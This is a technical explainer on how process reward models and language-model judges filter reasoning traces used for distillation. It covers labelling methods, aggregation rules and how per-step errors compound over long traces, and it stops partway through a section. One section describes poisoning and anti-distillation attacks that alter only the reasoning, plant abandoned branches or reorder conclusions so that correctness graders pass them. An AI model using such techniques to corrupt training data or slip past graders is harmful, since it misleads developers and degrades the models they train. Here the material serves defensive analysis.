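# Process reward models and language-model judges as filters for reasoning datasets

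## Reasoning traces, distillation and the job of a filter

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before or alongside its final answer. Developers collect traces in bulk from a strong model and train a smaller model to write the same way. Some of the traces are wrong, so a number of developers filter them with a second model that grades the reasoning, and discard those that score badly. The grader can be a process reward model, which is trained to score each step, or a judge, which is a general language model prompted to do the grading.

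### What a trace contains

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model of that name, includes a typical example of a reasoning trace. The problem concerns n positive numbers that add up to 17. It defines S_n as a minimum over all such sets of numbers, and the task is to find the one n for which S_n is a whole number. The model's response opens with the trace, enclosed between two markers. The model first represents the problem as a staircase path, then switches to calculus and arrives at S_n = √(n⁴ + 289). After writing "Wait, that seems too simplified", it rechecks its steps, finds no error and continues to the answer, 12. A written solution follows the closing marker and gives the same argument in a tidier, much shorter form, without the hesitation.

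A filter has to process raw traces, which are long. DeepSeek's training samples average 5,355 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the mathematical ones average about 6,100. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) gives 4,096 to 20,000 tokens as a common range. Much of that length consists of detours and second attempts, which are normal in sound reasoning too.

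### How distillation uses traces

Distillation trains one model, the student, on text produced by another, the teacher. Papers such as *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) usually credit the technique to Hinton and colleagues, who described it in 2015. A student can learn from the teacher's answers alone, but traces are more useful because, as OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* points out, they can contain information that the final answer leaves out.

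The training itself is ordinary next-token prediction. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, write the teacher's output as y = (r, a), a trace r followed by an answer a, and give the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, q)$$

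Here q is the question, T is the number of tokens in the output, and p_θ is the probability that the student, with parameters θ, assigns to the teacher's next token given the question and all earlier tokens. Training raises this probability at each position. *Compress-Distill* (2026) describes the same procedure and restricts the loss to the teacher's output, so the student does not learn to write the questions.

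No term in this formula depends on whether a statement is true, so a false step adds to the sum in the same way as a sound one. Most of the terms come from reasoning rather than from the answer, since the trace usually makes up most of the output. But some tokens change the student more than others. Ding and colleagues derive the squared size of the gradient (the signal that changes the student) for a single token, measured at the student's output scores, as Σp_i² + 1 − 2p_y, where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and p_y is the probability the student gives to the teacher's token. This goes to zero as p_y approaches 1, so tokens that the student already predicts with confidence teach it almost nothing, while improbable ones produce large updates.

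DeepSeek used the method on a large scale, fine-tuning open Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples generated with DeepSeek-R1, with no further training stage. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) describes the OpenThoughts project, which publishes open datasets of the same kind. Each entry contains a question, the teacher's thinking and its answer, and the collection has grown from 114,000 entries to 1.2 million. In The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents to describe how distillation has spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use.

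### The final-answer check and what it misses

The most obvious reason to filter training data is that a model can learn the mistakes in it, as *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges. The most common filter keeps a trace only if its final answer matches a reference answer. The OpenThoughts project built its 114,000-entry set by matching answers in mathematics and running unit tests (small programs that check a piece of code) on programming tasks. DeepSeek sampled several responses to each prompt and kept the correct ones. When it could not judge a response with a fixed rule, it had another of its models compare the response with the reference answer. It also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs, because they were hard to read.

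Where a reference answer exists, a final-answer check takes little compute and its result is hard to dispute, but it does not cover the steps. An invented example shows how much it can miss. A floor measures 3 metres by 6 metres, tiles of one square metre cost £5 each, and the task is to find the cost of tiling the floor.

1. Each tile covers one square metre, so the number of tiles equals the area of the floor in square metres.
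2. The area is 2 × (3 + 6) = 18 square metres.
3. Eighteen tiles at £5 each cost 18 × 5 = £90.

The final-answer check keeps this trace because the answer is right, but step 2 is wrong. It calculates the floor's perimeter, 2 × (3 + 6), instead of its area, 3 × 6. Both come to 18, but the only other rectangle with whole-number sides whose perimeter and area are numerically equal is the 4-by-4 square. A student that learns the rule in step 2 will price a 4-by-6 floor at £100 instead of £120.

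Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sort such cases into six types. The tiling example belongs with what they call numerical coincidence; their own specimen cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4. In other cases the model

- tries a few values of n and declares a rule proved for all of them;
- gets −5 instead of 5 when the question only needs the absolute value;
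- divides by x without checking that x is not zero;
- assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which the case in question happens to be.

The remaining type is the "miracle step" of the paper's title, in which the correct result appears after confused working, with no derivation to support it.

### What counts as a flawed trace

A flawed trace, then, is one with an ordinary reasoning error that nobody planted. The definition sounds simple, but it needs a ruling on what counts as an error. The strictest version is the one in *Right Is Not Enough* (2025). Let V(s_i) be 1 if step s_i is free of error, given the problem and the steps before it, and 0 otherwise. The correctness of the whole solution is then the product

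$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} V(s_i)$$

so one bad step brings the total to zero. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) includes a grading prompt in the same spirit. Under it, random guesses and skipped steps count as flaws alongside errors of logic and arithmetic, and the grader has to name the earliest step at which the reasoning fails.

That standard is reasonable for a written solution but far too harsh for a raw trace. A model that tries a bad approach, notices and drops it has written at least one false step, so the product is zero however good the rest is. The grading instructions in *OPV* (2025) count a step that looks wrong as correct if the model later revises it accurately, and they accept a solution with several approaches if one is sound and reaches correct conclusions. The same text can pass under one standard and fail under the other, so a grader's error rate is always relative to the rule the human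 annotators followed.

### Manipulated traces

A trace can also be poor training material without containing any error. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) lists missing steps, needless elaboration and phrasing unfamiliar to the student as reasons why a trace with a correct answer may still teach badly. Someone who wants to influence a student can therefore do so without introducing errors into its training traces. A manipulated trace is one that somebody has altered on purpose to change or harm the student trained on it.

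Two kinds of people have a motive to alter reasoning traces. One is an attacker who publishes a dataset, or slips entries into one, hoping that others will train on it. Foerster and colleagues describe an attack that changes only the reasoning and leaves the question and final answer clean. They argue that it is hard to detect because prompts and answers are easier to verify than traces, which often contain mistakes and roundabout arguments anyway. The other is the owner of the teacher model, who may not want outsiders to copy it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* covers rewriting traces to weaken a student trained on them and rewriting them to hide a watermark.

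A grader built to find flawed traces may well miss these. Ding and colleagues' method, for example, keeps the final answer and nearly all of the information in a trace, but removes conversational filler such as "Hmm" and "Wait" and moves each intermediate conclusion in front of the reasoning that leads to it. Human readers can follow this order easily, since mathematicians often state a lemma before they prove it, but a student model that learns to write this way has to produce each conclusion before it has done the work. Applied to a corrected version of the tiling problem, the rewriting would give "The floor needs 18 tiles, because 3 × 6 = 18", which is true. A grader with perfect judgement about mathematical correctness should pass it. Making the grader more accurate on flawed traces would not help, because the damage comes from the order of the steps and the grader tests only whether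 they are correct.

Some manipulated traces do contain false statements, and a correctness grader may catch those. Researchers have tested this directly on judges. But tolerance for detours helps the attacker, because a rule that accepts a wrong branch once the trace has abandoned it will also accept a planted branch that the trace later abandons.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

Take an invented set of 1,000 traces, of which 100 are flawed, and a filter that flags 170.

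| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed traces | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good traces | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is the share of flawed traces that the filter flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. Papers also call it recall or the true positive rate. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of good traces that it flags: 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision runs the other way and starts from the flags. Of the 170 flagged traces 80 are flawed, which makes 47%. F1 combines precision and catch rate in one number through their harmonic mean:

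$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{catch rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{catch rate}}$$

This filter has an F1 of 59%. Because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and catch rate, it stays close to the lower of the two, so a filter cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything. That would give a catch rate of 100%, a precision of 10% and an F1 of 18%.

Precision and F1 depend on the share of flawed traces in the dataset as well as on the filter's catch rate and false-alarm rate. If only 20 of the 1,000 traces were flawed and both rates stayed the same, the filter would flag 16 flawed traces and 98 good ones, and its precision would drop to 14%. A precision figure from a benchmark where half the solutions are wrong therefore does not apply to a training set where few are. The same measures can be used for single steps, but a rate per step is a different quantity from a rate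 per trace.

Mang and colleagues use "false positive" for a solution that reaches the correct answer by unsound reasoning, because a final-answer check wrongly passes it. The table above instead counts a flag as positive, so the same solution would be a miss if the filter kept it.

### What a developer needs to know

Whether a grader is worth running over a training set depends on how accurately it grades long traces, how well it detects wrong steps that look plausible, and how much it costs to run.

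A raw trace is much longer than a ten-line solution, so the grader has many more chances to make a mistake. It must find one bad step among many good ones without flagging harmless detours. Good results on short written solutions are weak evidence that it can do this on raw traces.

Step 2 of the tiling example is a typical plausible error. Its sum is right, its formula is familiar and the result agrees with the reference answer, so a grader that checks only the calculation will not flag it. Arithmetic slips are easier to notice. If a grader catches those but misses plausible errors, its overall catch rate will make it look better than it is on any test set where most errors are arithmetic slips.

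Filtering costs more as the dataset grows. DeepSeek's 804,745 samples at 5,355 tokens each total about 4.3 billion tokens, and a grader that reads every trace once has to process all of them. Any explanations it generates for its verdicts add more tokens. False alarms also waste the money the developer spent generating the good traces that the filter discards.

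## How process reward models and language-model judges grade steps

A process reward model (PRM) is a language model retrained as a classifier that scores each step of a trace from 0 to 1. A language-model judge usually grades steps in words, and its prompt defines what counts as a correct step. A PRM learns this definition from labelled examples, so its weaknesses come largely from how its developers obtained the labels.

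### From text to step scores

Developers first split the text into steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) treated each line as a step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) did the same, after fine-tuning the model that wrote the solutions to put one step on each line. Alibaba's Qwen team split at blank lines in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). These rules suit tidy written solutions. On a raw reasoning trace, the blank-line rule will also produce steps like "Wait, that seems too simplified", which contains no mathematical claim to grade.

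Each step then needs a label y_t, which is 1 if the step is correct and 0 if it is not. During training the PRM, with parameters φ, processes the question q and every step up to and including step t, and outputs a score

$$r_t = R_\phi(q, s_1, \ldots, s_t)$$

Training makes the cross-entropy between scores and labels as small as possible. For a trace of n steps, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, write it as

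$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\,y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\,\right]$$

Suppose a step is wrong, so y_t = 0. If the PRM scores it 0.9, the step adds −ln(0.1), about 2.30, to the sum. If the PRM scores it 0.1, the step adds about 0.11. Confident mistakes add the most to the sum, so they produce the largest corrections.

There are two common ways to get a score from a language model. Zhang and colleagues replaced the output layer that predicts the next word with two small layers that return a single value, which they read at the last token of each step. Lightman and colleagues kept the output layer and trained the model to predict a label token at the end of each step. The score is the probability of that token. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains a PRM for software testing, still uses the label-token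 method.

The PRM can score all the steps in one pass over the text, which makes it fast. But the score for step 12 depends only on the question and steps 1 to 12, so if step 15 corrects a mistake in step 12, the correction can't affect that score. A PRM of this design therefore can't apply the grading rule in *OPV*, which excuses a mistake that the model later revises. Only the rule that combines the step scores can allow for such corrections.

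### Labels from human annotators

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind collected labels on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Annotators read the problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A mistake was major if the step contained incorrect information or would have to be undone to reach the correct solution. Steps before the mark were labelled "correct", and the marked step and all later ones "incorrect". Each label therefore shows whether the solution is sound up to that point, and a good step that follows a major mistake is labelled incorrect. The team discarded about a fifth of the data because annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous. That left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 labels, or about six per solution.

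PRM800K, the dataset that Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published six months later, is much larger, with 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. After removing quality-control items and steps that annotators could not finish, the team trained on about 800,000 labels from 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Annotators saw the final answer but not a reference solution, which might have biased them towards one method. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers' labels on at least 75% of a 30-question test.

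The labelling scheme has three values:

- neutral, for a step that is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify;
- positive, for a step that meets the same conditions and also makes progress towards the solution;
- negative, for everything else.

According to the paper, annotators might also label a subtly misleading step "neutral." Lightman and colleagues got their best results by treating neutral steps as positive, even though a subtly misleading step is close to the kind of plausible error that a filter most needs to catch.

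For about 95% of the labels, annotators worked through a complete solution and stopped at the first negative step. This saves work, since the first mistake is enough to show that a solution is flawed, but it leaves the PRM with almost no labelled examples of what happens after a mistake. When a raw trace contains a mistake and later corrects it, the PRM's scores for the steps after the mistake are therefore extrapolations.

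The team mostly chose to label solutions that the current best PRM rated highly but whose final answer was wrong, because the PRM must have missed at least one mistake in each. In a smaller-scale experiment, the team estimated that this selection made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling solutions at random. It should also help the trained PRM catch plausible errors, since an earlier PRM had already rated the selected solutions highly. But only 14% of the labelled solutions reach the correct answer, whereas a filter that runs after a final-answer check receives only solutions that do.

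The finished PRM still missed some errors, and Lightman and colleagues print a few. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The solution has the correct total of 30 possible outcomes, but it includes only five ways to exchange the same colour, one for each colour. Bob's bag contains two balls of the colour he received, so there are ten ways, and the probability is 1/3 instead of 1/6. The PRM passed the faulty step, in which the arithmetic is correct but the outcomes are miscounted.

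### Labels from sampled continuations

Labelling by hand is too expensive for most developers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with random sampling, which is why the results are known as Monte Carlo labels. To label step s_t, a second model, the completer, takes the solution up to that step and finishes it N times. This gives N final answers a_1, …, a_N, which a program compares with the reference answer a\*. The soft label is the share that match:

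$$y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the reference answer and 0 if none does. If three of eight do, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375. With N = 8 continuations, Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions without annotators. The method needs a reference answer for every training problem, so it can be used only where a final-answer check would also work.

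Xie and colleagues sort the mistakes in these labels into two types, both caused by what the completer does after the step. A wrong step can get a high label because the completer corrects the error and reaches the right answer, and a correct step can get a low label because the completer makes an unrelated mistake later.

Taking more samples does not solve the problem with hard labels. Suppose that a continuation from a certain wrong step recovers 10% of the time. With four continuations, the chance that at least one recovers, and so gives the step a label of 1, is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. With eight it is 57%. Correct steps on difficult problems also become more likely to get a label of 1, so increasing the number of continuations, N, mislabels fewer correct steps but more wrong ones. Wang and colleagues annotated 160 steps from GSM8K by hand and found that hard labels were 86% accurate at N =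 4 and less accurate at higher N, which they attributed to wrong steps being labeled as correct.

The 86% figure comes from a small sample of easy problems. On human-labelled steps from PRM800K, Xie and colleagues measured only 61% to 67% accuracy, depending on the completer. PRM800K's problems are harder, and Lightman and colleagues picked most of its solutions because they looked convincing. Labels from a completer with 32 billion parameters were 63% accurate, compared with about 66% for labels from specialised mathematical models with 1.5 billion. These models differ in more than size, but the result fits the idea that stronger completers repair more of the wrong steps they are given.

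The tiling trace from the previous section shows that a wrong step can get a high label even when the continuation never corrects it. The trace's second step gives the perimeter in place of the area. A completer that continues from there multiplies 18 by £5 and reaches the reference answer of £90. If all eight continuations do this, the step gets a soft label of 1.0. A final-answer check also misses this kind of flaw, so Monte Carlo labels are least reliable on the traces that a developer would most like to filter out.

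### Correctness and chance of success

These errors stem from a difference in what the labels measure. Wang and colleagues define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues object that this describes a value model, which predicts future success, whereas a PRM should determine whether the current step is correct.

A step's correctness and the completer's chance of success from that step can differ widely. If the completer solves a hard problem one time in twenty, a correct first step that merely introduces a variable will have a soft label of around 0.05. An obvious sign error in an easy problem may have a label close to 1 if the completer nearly always spots it. Changing the completer also changes the chance of success without affecting whether the step is correct.

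The chance of reaching the right answer is arguably the better measure for choosing the next step in a search, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. It is much less useful for filtering traces that have already passed a final-answer check, because by the last step that chance is 1, regardless of the quality of the earlier steps.

A PRM that has learned to predict success may grade little besides the final answer. To test for this, Zhang and colleagues recorded where in each response a PRM gave its lowest score. For four openly available PRMs, the lowest score fell on the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of responses. Filtering with such a model largely repeats the final-answer check but takes more compute.

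Uesato and colleagues found some evidence in the other direction. They trained a reward model on labels that recorded only whether the final answer was right, and its scores agreed more closely with human step labels than with those outcome labels. A plausible reason is that in grade-school arithmetic the easiest way to predict a wrong answer is to find the wrong step. The researchers warn that the effect may be specific to GSM8K. It should weaken where wrong steps often lead to right answers.

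### Combining and repairing labels

A language-model judge can label steps directly. Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on three datasets: about 860,000 solutions with Monte Carlo labels, the same solutions with labels from a judge, and 264,000 human-labeled samples from PRM800K. The PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding the first error in a solution, even though its dataset was the smallest, and the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels was the worst.

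Their remedy was to keep only the solutions on which the two automatic methods agree. The procedure has three stages:

1. Label each step with eight continuations, and count it as wrong only if all eight fail.
2. Have a judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, check the same solution paragraph by paragraph.
3. Keep the solution only if both methods put the first error at the same step.

About 40% of the solutions passed the filter. A PRM trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set, and clearly better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels. For the PRMs that the team released, filtering reduced three million samples to 1.5 million. After filtering, hard labels worked much better than soft ones, which fits the view that correctness should be yes or no.

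Requiring the two methods to agree filters out a wrong label only if one of them labels the step correctly. In the tiling trace, the Monte Carlo label for step 2 is wrong, so the result depends on the judge. If the judge notices the perimeter error, the two methods disagree and the solution is removed from the training set. If it checks only the multiplication, both methods pass the step, and the PRM learns from a false label that looks well supported. In both cases, the PRM gets no correctly labelled example of the mistake.

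Xie and colleagues try to repair the labels instead of discarding them. For each continuation that reaches the right answer, a judge checks whether a later step explicitly corrects the step being labeled. If so, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. This raised label accuracy on PRM800K to 67–69% with a 7-billion-parameter judge and to at most 71% with a larger one. The method corrects only high labels given to wrong steps, because a failed continuation contains no sign that the step before it was sound.

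To fix the remaining errors, the PRM revises its own training labels. After a first round of training, it scores every step again. Where its score r_t differs from the label by more than a threshold δ, the score replaces the label, and training starts over. With δ at 0.5, a step labelled 0 that the PRM scores 0.9 gets a new label of 0.9. The paper justifies trusting the PRM over the label on the grounds that few wrong labels remain after the first repair, but by its own figures, about three in ten labels on PRM800K are still wrong. The PRM could easily have reinforced its own mistakes, but on balance it apparently did not, since the full procedure improved its score for locating errors by 27 points on a human-annotated benchmark.

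Labels from a judge need checking as well. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for systems that answer questions by searching documents, using labels from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The research team checked 50 examples by hand and agreed with 84% of the step labels. In a second audit, by a frontier model, Cohen's kappa (0 for chance-level agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.82 for steps that give an answer but only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning. The low agreement on reasoning steps matters because a trace filter has to grade them. However, they made up just a tenth of the audit, and judging whether reasoning adds useful information is more subjective than judging whether it is correct.

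If a step can be written in formal logic, software can determine whether it is valid. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) rewrites the steps of logic problems as independent inferences and checks each with Z3, an automatic solver. For word problems, a language model must first translate the problem into the notation of a proof assistant, and a translation error could give a correct step the wrong label.

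### Prompting a judge

A judge needs only a prompt, with no labels. Zhang and colleagues used a typical one, which presents the problem and the solution, with each paragraph between numbered tags, and asks the judge to analyze every paragraph in order, recalculating where that helps. If the judge finds an error, it must explain the error, skip the remaining paragraphs because they may depend on it, and end with the word "Incorrect". A judge given this prompt unchanged would reject any raw trace with an early error, even if the model later corrected it.

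*PRISM* (2026) prompts the judge to keep grading after an error. The judge gets the whole trace in one call and returns one line per step, with a note of at most twelve words and a score. The score is +1 for a sound step, 0 for one that is correct but trivial, and −1 for a wrong one. Later steps that depend on a wrong step also get −1. For the tiling trace, a judge that spotted the error would give +1, −1 and −1, because the last step takes its 18 from the step before. A judge that graded each step on its own would pass the last step, since 18 × 5 is 90. The share of good steps would then be two thirds, compared with one third under *PRISM*'s method.

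*VersaPRM* (2025) grades individual steps as GOOD, OK or BAD. Under its rubric, a step can be GOOD even if it turns out to lead in the wrong direction, provided that the approach was logical, and filler such as restatements and encouragement counts as OK. Both rules suit raw traces. But the judge must also mark a step BAD if checking it would take extensive effort, which could penalise the most difficult correct steps.

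A developer can give the judge the whole trace in one call or make a separate call for each step. With one call, the judge can use later steps to recognise that an earlier one was a detour, which a left-to-right PRM cannot do. Separate calls let the judge focus on one step at a time, but each call has to include the steps before it. For a trace of 60 steps with 100 tokens each, a single call processes 6,000 tokens and separate calls process 183,000, unless the system can reuse its earlier processing.

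*ScalePRM* (2025) compares three forms of judge verdict: a yes or no on the final answer, a list of step verdicts followed by an overall one, and the same list with a written reason before each verdict. Only the last two are useful for finding flawed steps. A developer with access to the judge's token probabilities can use the probability of the word "correct" as a step score, as in a PRM.

Another way to get a number is to run the judge several times and count votes. If each run is right 80% of the time and the runs are independent, the majority of three is right about 90% of the time. In practice the runs are not independent, because they share a model and a prompt. Voting will remove careless slips that appear in only some runs, but it will do little about an error that the judge misses every time. *PRISM* instead sets the sampling temperature to 0, which makes the output as repeatable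 as possible and leaves little or no variation between runs for voting to use.

Judges can also compare two traces and pick the better one. Zhang and colleagues ran such comparisons as a knockout tournament among eight solutions to the same problem. A tournament produces a winner even if all eight solutions are flawed, so it is better suited to picking the best of several traces than to checking whether a trace is sound.

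Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found in *Process Reward Models That Think* that prompted judges can fail for reasons unrelated to mathematics. When they used reasoning models as judges, changing a few words of the instructions moved the F1 score by 3 to 4 points. Many outputs contained no usable verdict. Some models solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the given solution, and others looped until they ran out of tokens. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, accurate checks usually took fewer than 3,000 tokens, while inaccurate ones clustered around 7,000 to 8,000.

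A developer has to decide whether to keep traces that get no verdict. Keeping them lets unchecked material into the training set, but dropping them removes traces that are merely hard to check. Longer and more difficult traces would probably be dropped most often, and these may be the ones the student model can learn the most from.

### Generative PRMs

A generative PRM combines the two kinds of grader. It writes out a check of the step, like a judge, but developers have trained it to grade steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes two stages, thinking and judging, in which the model generates a critique and then uses it to score the step. Not all papers use the term this way. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) applies it to models that only predict a special token after each step, with no written check. By that definition, the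 PRM of Lightman and colleagues is generative too.

Khalifa and colleagues built their version, ThinkPRM, to fix the failures they had seen in prompted judges. They had a reasoning model write checks of solutions from PRM800K and kept 1,000 that gave a readable verdict for each step, matched the human label on every step, and stayed below a set length. Fine-tuning a model of 32 billion parameters on these checks took four and a half hours on one graphics processor. After fine-tuning, all but one of the models gave usable verdicts more often, and the length of their checks settled at 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The training set draws on only about 8,000 human step labels. The researchers also trained the same base model as a conventional PRM on 712,000 labels, but it was worse at finding errors than ThinkPRM.

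Khalifa and colleagues selected checks whose verdicts were right without testing the reasoning behind them, a weakness similar to that of the final-answer check. They note that some spurious checks may remain. A check that approves a correct step for a bad reason passes all three conditions, and ThinkPRM then learns from it.

*GenPRM* (2025) adds code to the written check. The model writes a program that tests the step, a computer runs it, and the model gives its verdict after seeing the result. The score is the probability of the word "Yes". *AgentV-RL* (2026) has the model first list the checks it will make, then work through them over several turns with at most three calls to Python. Running code is good at catching arithmetic slips, but whether it catches plausible errors depends on what the code tests. Evaluating 2 × (3 + 6) returns 18 and appears to confirm the second step of the tiling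 trace, but a program that calculates the area independently and also tries a floor of another size would expose the error.

Other recent work tries to do without step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to check a solution in writing, give a verdict on each step and predict whether the final answer is right. Only the prediction earns a reward. The model is expected to learn to check steps because doing so helps it predict the outcome. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists related methods, including PRIME, which derives step rewards from outcome labels alone.

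The approach needs few resources, and it is reasonable where wrong steps usually lead to wrong answers. But for the tiling trace, the model earns the full reward by predicting that £90 is right, whether or not it flags the perimeter. Flagging it might even lower the reward, if the model tends to infer a wrong answer from a wrong step. So the training signal is again weakest on flawed traces with correct answers.

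### From step scores to keep or drop

A filter makes one decision per trace, so it needs an aggregation rule to combine the step scores into one number, and a threshold to compare that number with. Suppose a PRM scores the five steps of a trace 0.98, 0.95, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.92, and the developer drops traces below 0.5.

| Rule | Calculation | Trace score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | lowest of the five | 0.40 | drop |
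| Product | 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.92 | 0.31 | drop |
| Mean | 4.15 ÷ 5 | 0.83 | keep |
| Last | score of step 5 | 0.92 | keep |

One low score has little effect on the mean. If step 3 had scored 0 instead of 0.40, the mean would still be 0.75 and the trace would stay. The last score does not directly reflect step 3.

Whether to keep the trace depends on step 3. It may be a failed attempt that step 4 abandons, in which case the later high scores are accurate and filtering by the minimum score discards a good trace. Or it may be an error that steps 4 and 5 build on, with the PRM scoring those two steps only for their internal logic. Because the PRM scores steps from left to right, the five scores are the same in both cases, and no aggregation rule can distinguish them.

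Which rule makes sense for combining step scores also depends on how the PRM's training data was labeled. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct, and Lightman and colleagues use it for this reason. They note that it slightly disadvantages solutions with many steps. Uesato and colleagues label each step by whether all the steps so far are correct. The last score is then an estimate for the whole solution, and multiplying the scores would count doubt about an early step again at every later step.

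A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels scores each step by estimating the chance of reaching the right answer from there. Zhang and colleagues argue that these estimates overlap too much to be multiplied, and that the minimum is no better because it uses the estimate from only one step. They recommend the last score for these PRMs, and the product or minimum for PRMs trained on labels from people or judges. This advice follows from the definitions, but practice varies. Wang and colleagues used the minimum with their Monte Carlo PRM, and Xie and colleagues used the mean for most of the PRMs they compared.

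Experiments provide limited guidance because nearly all of them test something other than filtering. Most use best-of-N, in which a PRM ranks N solutions to the same problem and the test is whether the top one has the right final answer. Lightman and colleagues scored solutions by the product or the minimum of their step scores, counting neutral steps as either good or bad, and all four combinations solved between 77.4% and 78.2% of problems. The rules that Zhang and colleagues compared mostly differed by a point or two, and the original Math-Shepherd model did slightly better with the minimum than with the last score, which they had recommended for it.

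The choice can still matter for a filter despite these small differences. Ranking only requires the better solution to score higher than the others, so it doesn't matter if all the scores are too high. A filter compares each score with a fixed threshold, and the same trace can score 0.31 or 0.92 depending on the choice, as in the table. Best-of-N also rewards right answers regardless of the steps. The last score can do well in that test because it predicts whether the answer is right, which a developer with a reference answer already knows.

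Choosing the threshold takes as much care as choosing the rule. When Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM to label data for smaller ones, they counted a step as wrong if the PRM gave it more than a 20% probability of being negative, because the PRM slightly favoured positive labels. If neutral steps count as positive, this is equivalent to a step threshold of 0.8, compared with 0.5 in the example. The right threshold depends on how the PRM's scores relate to errors in the developer's own traces, so the developer needs a sample of those traces with trusted labels to find it.

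## How step errors add up over long traces and large corpora

A grader that rarely errs on a single step can still make a poor filter. Its verdict on a trace depends on every step, and how reliable that verdict is depends on the share of traces in the corpus that are flawed. Short calculations show the size of both effects, though some assume that the grader's errors are independent, which is doubtful.

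### False alarms under the minimum rule

Under the minimum rule, a clean trace survives only if the grader raises no false alarm on any of its steps. Let a be the probability that the grader flags a good step. It passes one good step with probability 1 − a and, if its errors on different steps are independent, all n of them with probability (1 − a)ⁿ. The false-alarm rate for whole traces is therefore

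$$F = 1-(1-a)^n$$

If the per-step false-alarm rate *a* is 1%, the filter rejects 15% of clean traces at 16 steps, 63% at 100 and 87% at 200. These lengths are realistic. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 1,236 long traces and grouped the paragraphs of each into larger sections, with an average of 16 sections per trace and a maximum of 53. A grader that scores every paragraph instead of every section has many more chances to make an error.

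Flawed traces attract false alarms too. Suppose a trace has one bad step, which the grader flags with probability c. The filter keeps the trace only if the grader misses that step and passes the other n − 1, so the catch rate for whole traces is

$$C = 1-(1-c)(1-a)^{n-1}$$

With c at 60%, C rises from 66% at 16 steps to 95% at 200. That looks like an improvement, but all of it comes from false alarms that happen to fall in flawed traces. A better measure is the difference between the two rates:

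$$C - F = (c-a)(1-a)^{n-1}$$

This is the Youden index, which is 0 for a filter that flags traces at random and 1 for a perfect one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, uses it to measure how much of the true signal remains despite the noise. Here it falls from 0.51 at 16 steps to 0.22 at 100 and 0.08 at 200.

The traces that remain are no more likely to be flawed at 200 steps than at 16. Filtering multiplies the ratio of flawed to good traces by (1 − C)/(1 − F), which simplifies to (1 − c)/(1 − a), or about 0.40, regardless of n. But the filter discards more good traces as length increases. From equal numbers of clean 16-step and 200-step traces, it keeps 85% of the short ones and 13% of the long ones, so 86% of what is left is short. If long traces mostly come from hard problems, filtering also shifts the dataset toward easier ones.

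### One bad step under the mean rule

Suppose that n − 1 steps score g and one bad step scores b. The mean is then

$$\bar r = g-\frac{g-b}{n}$$

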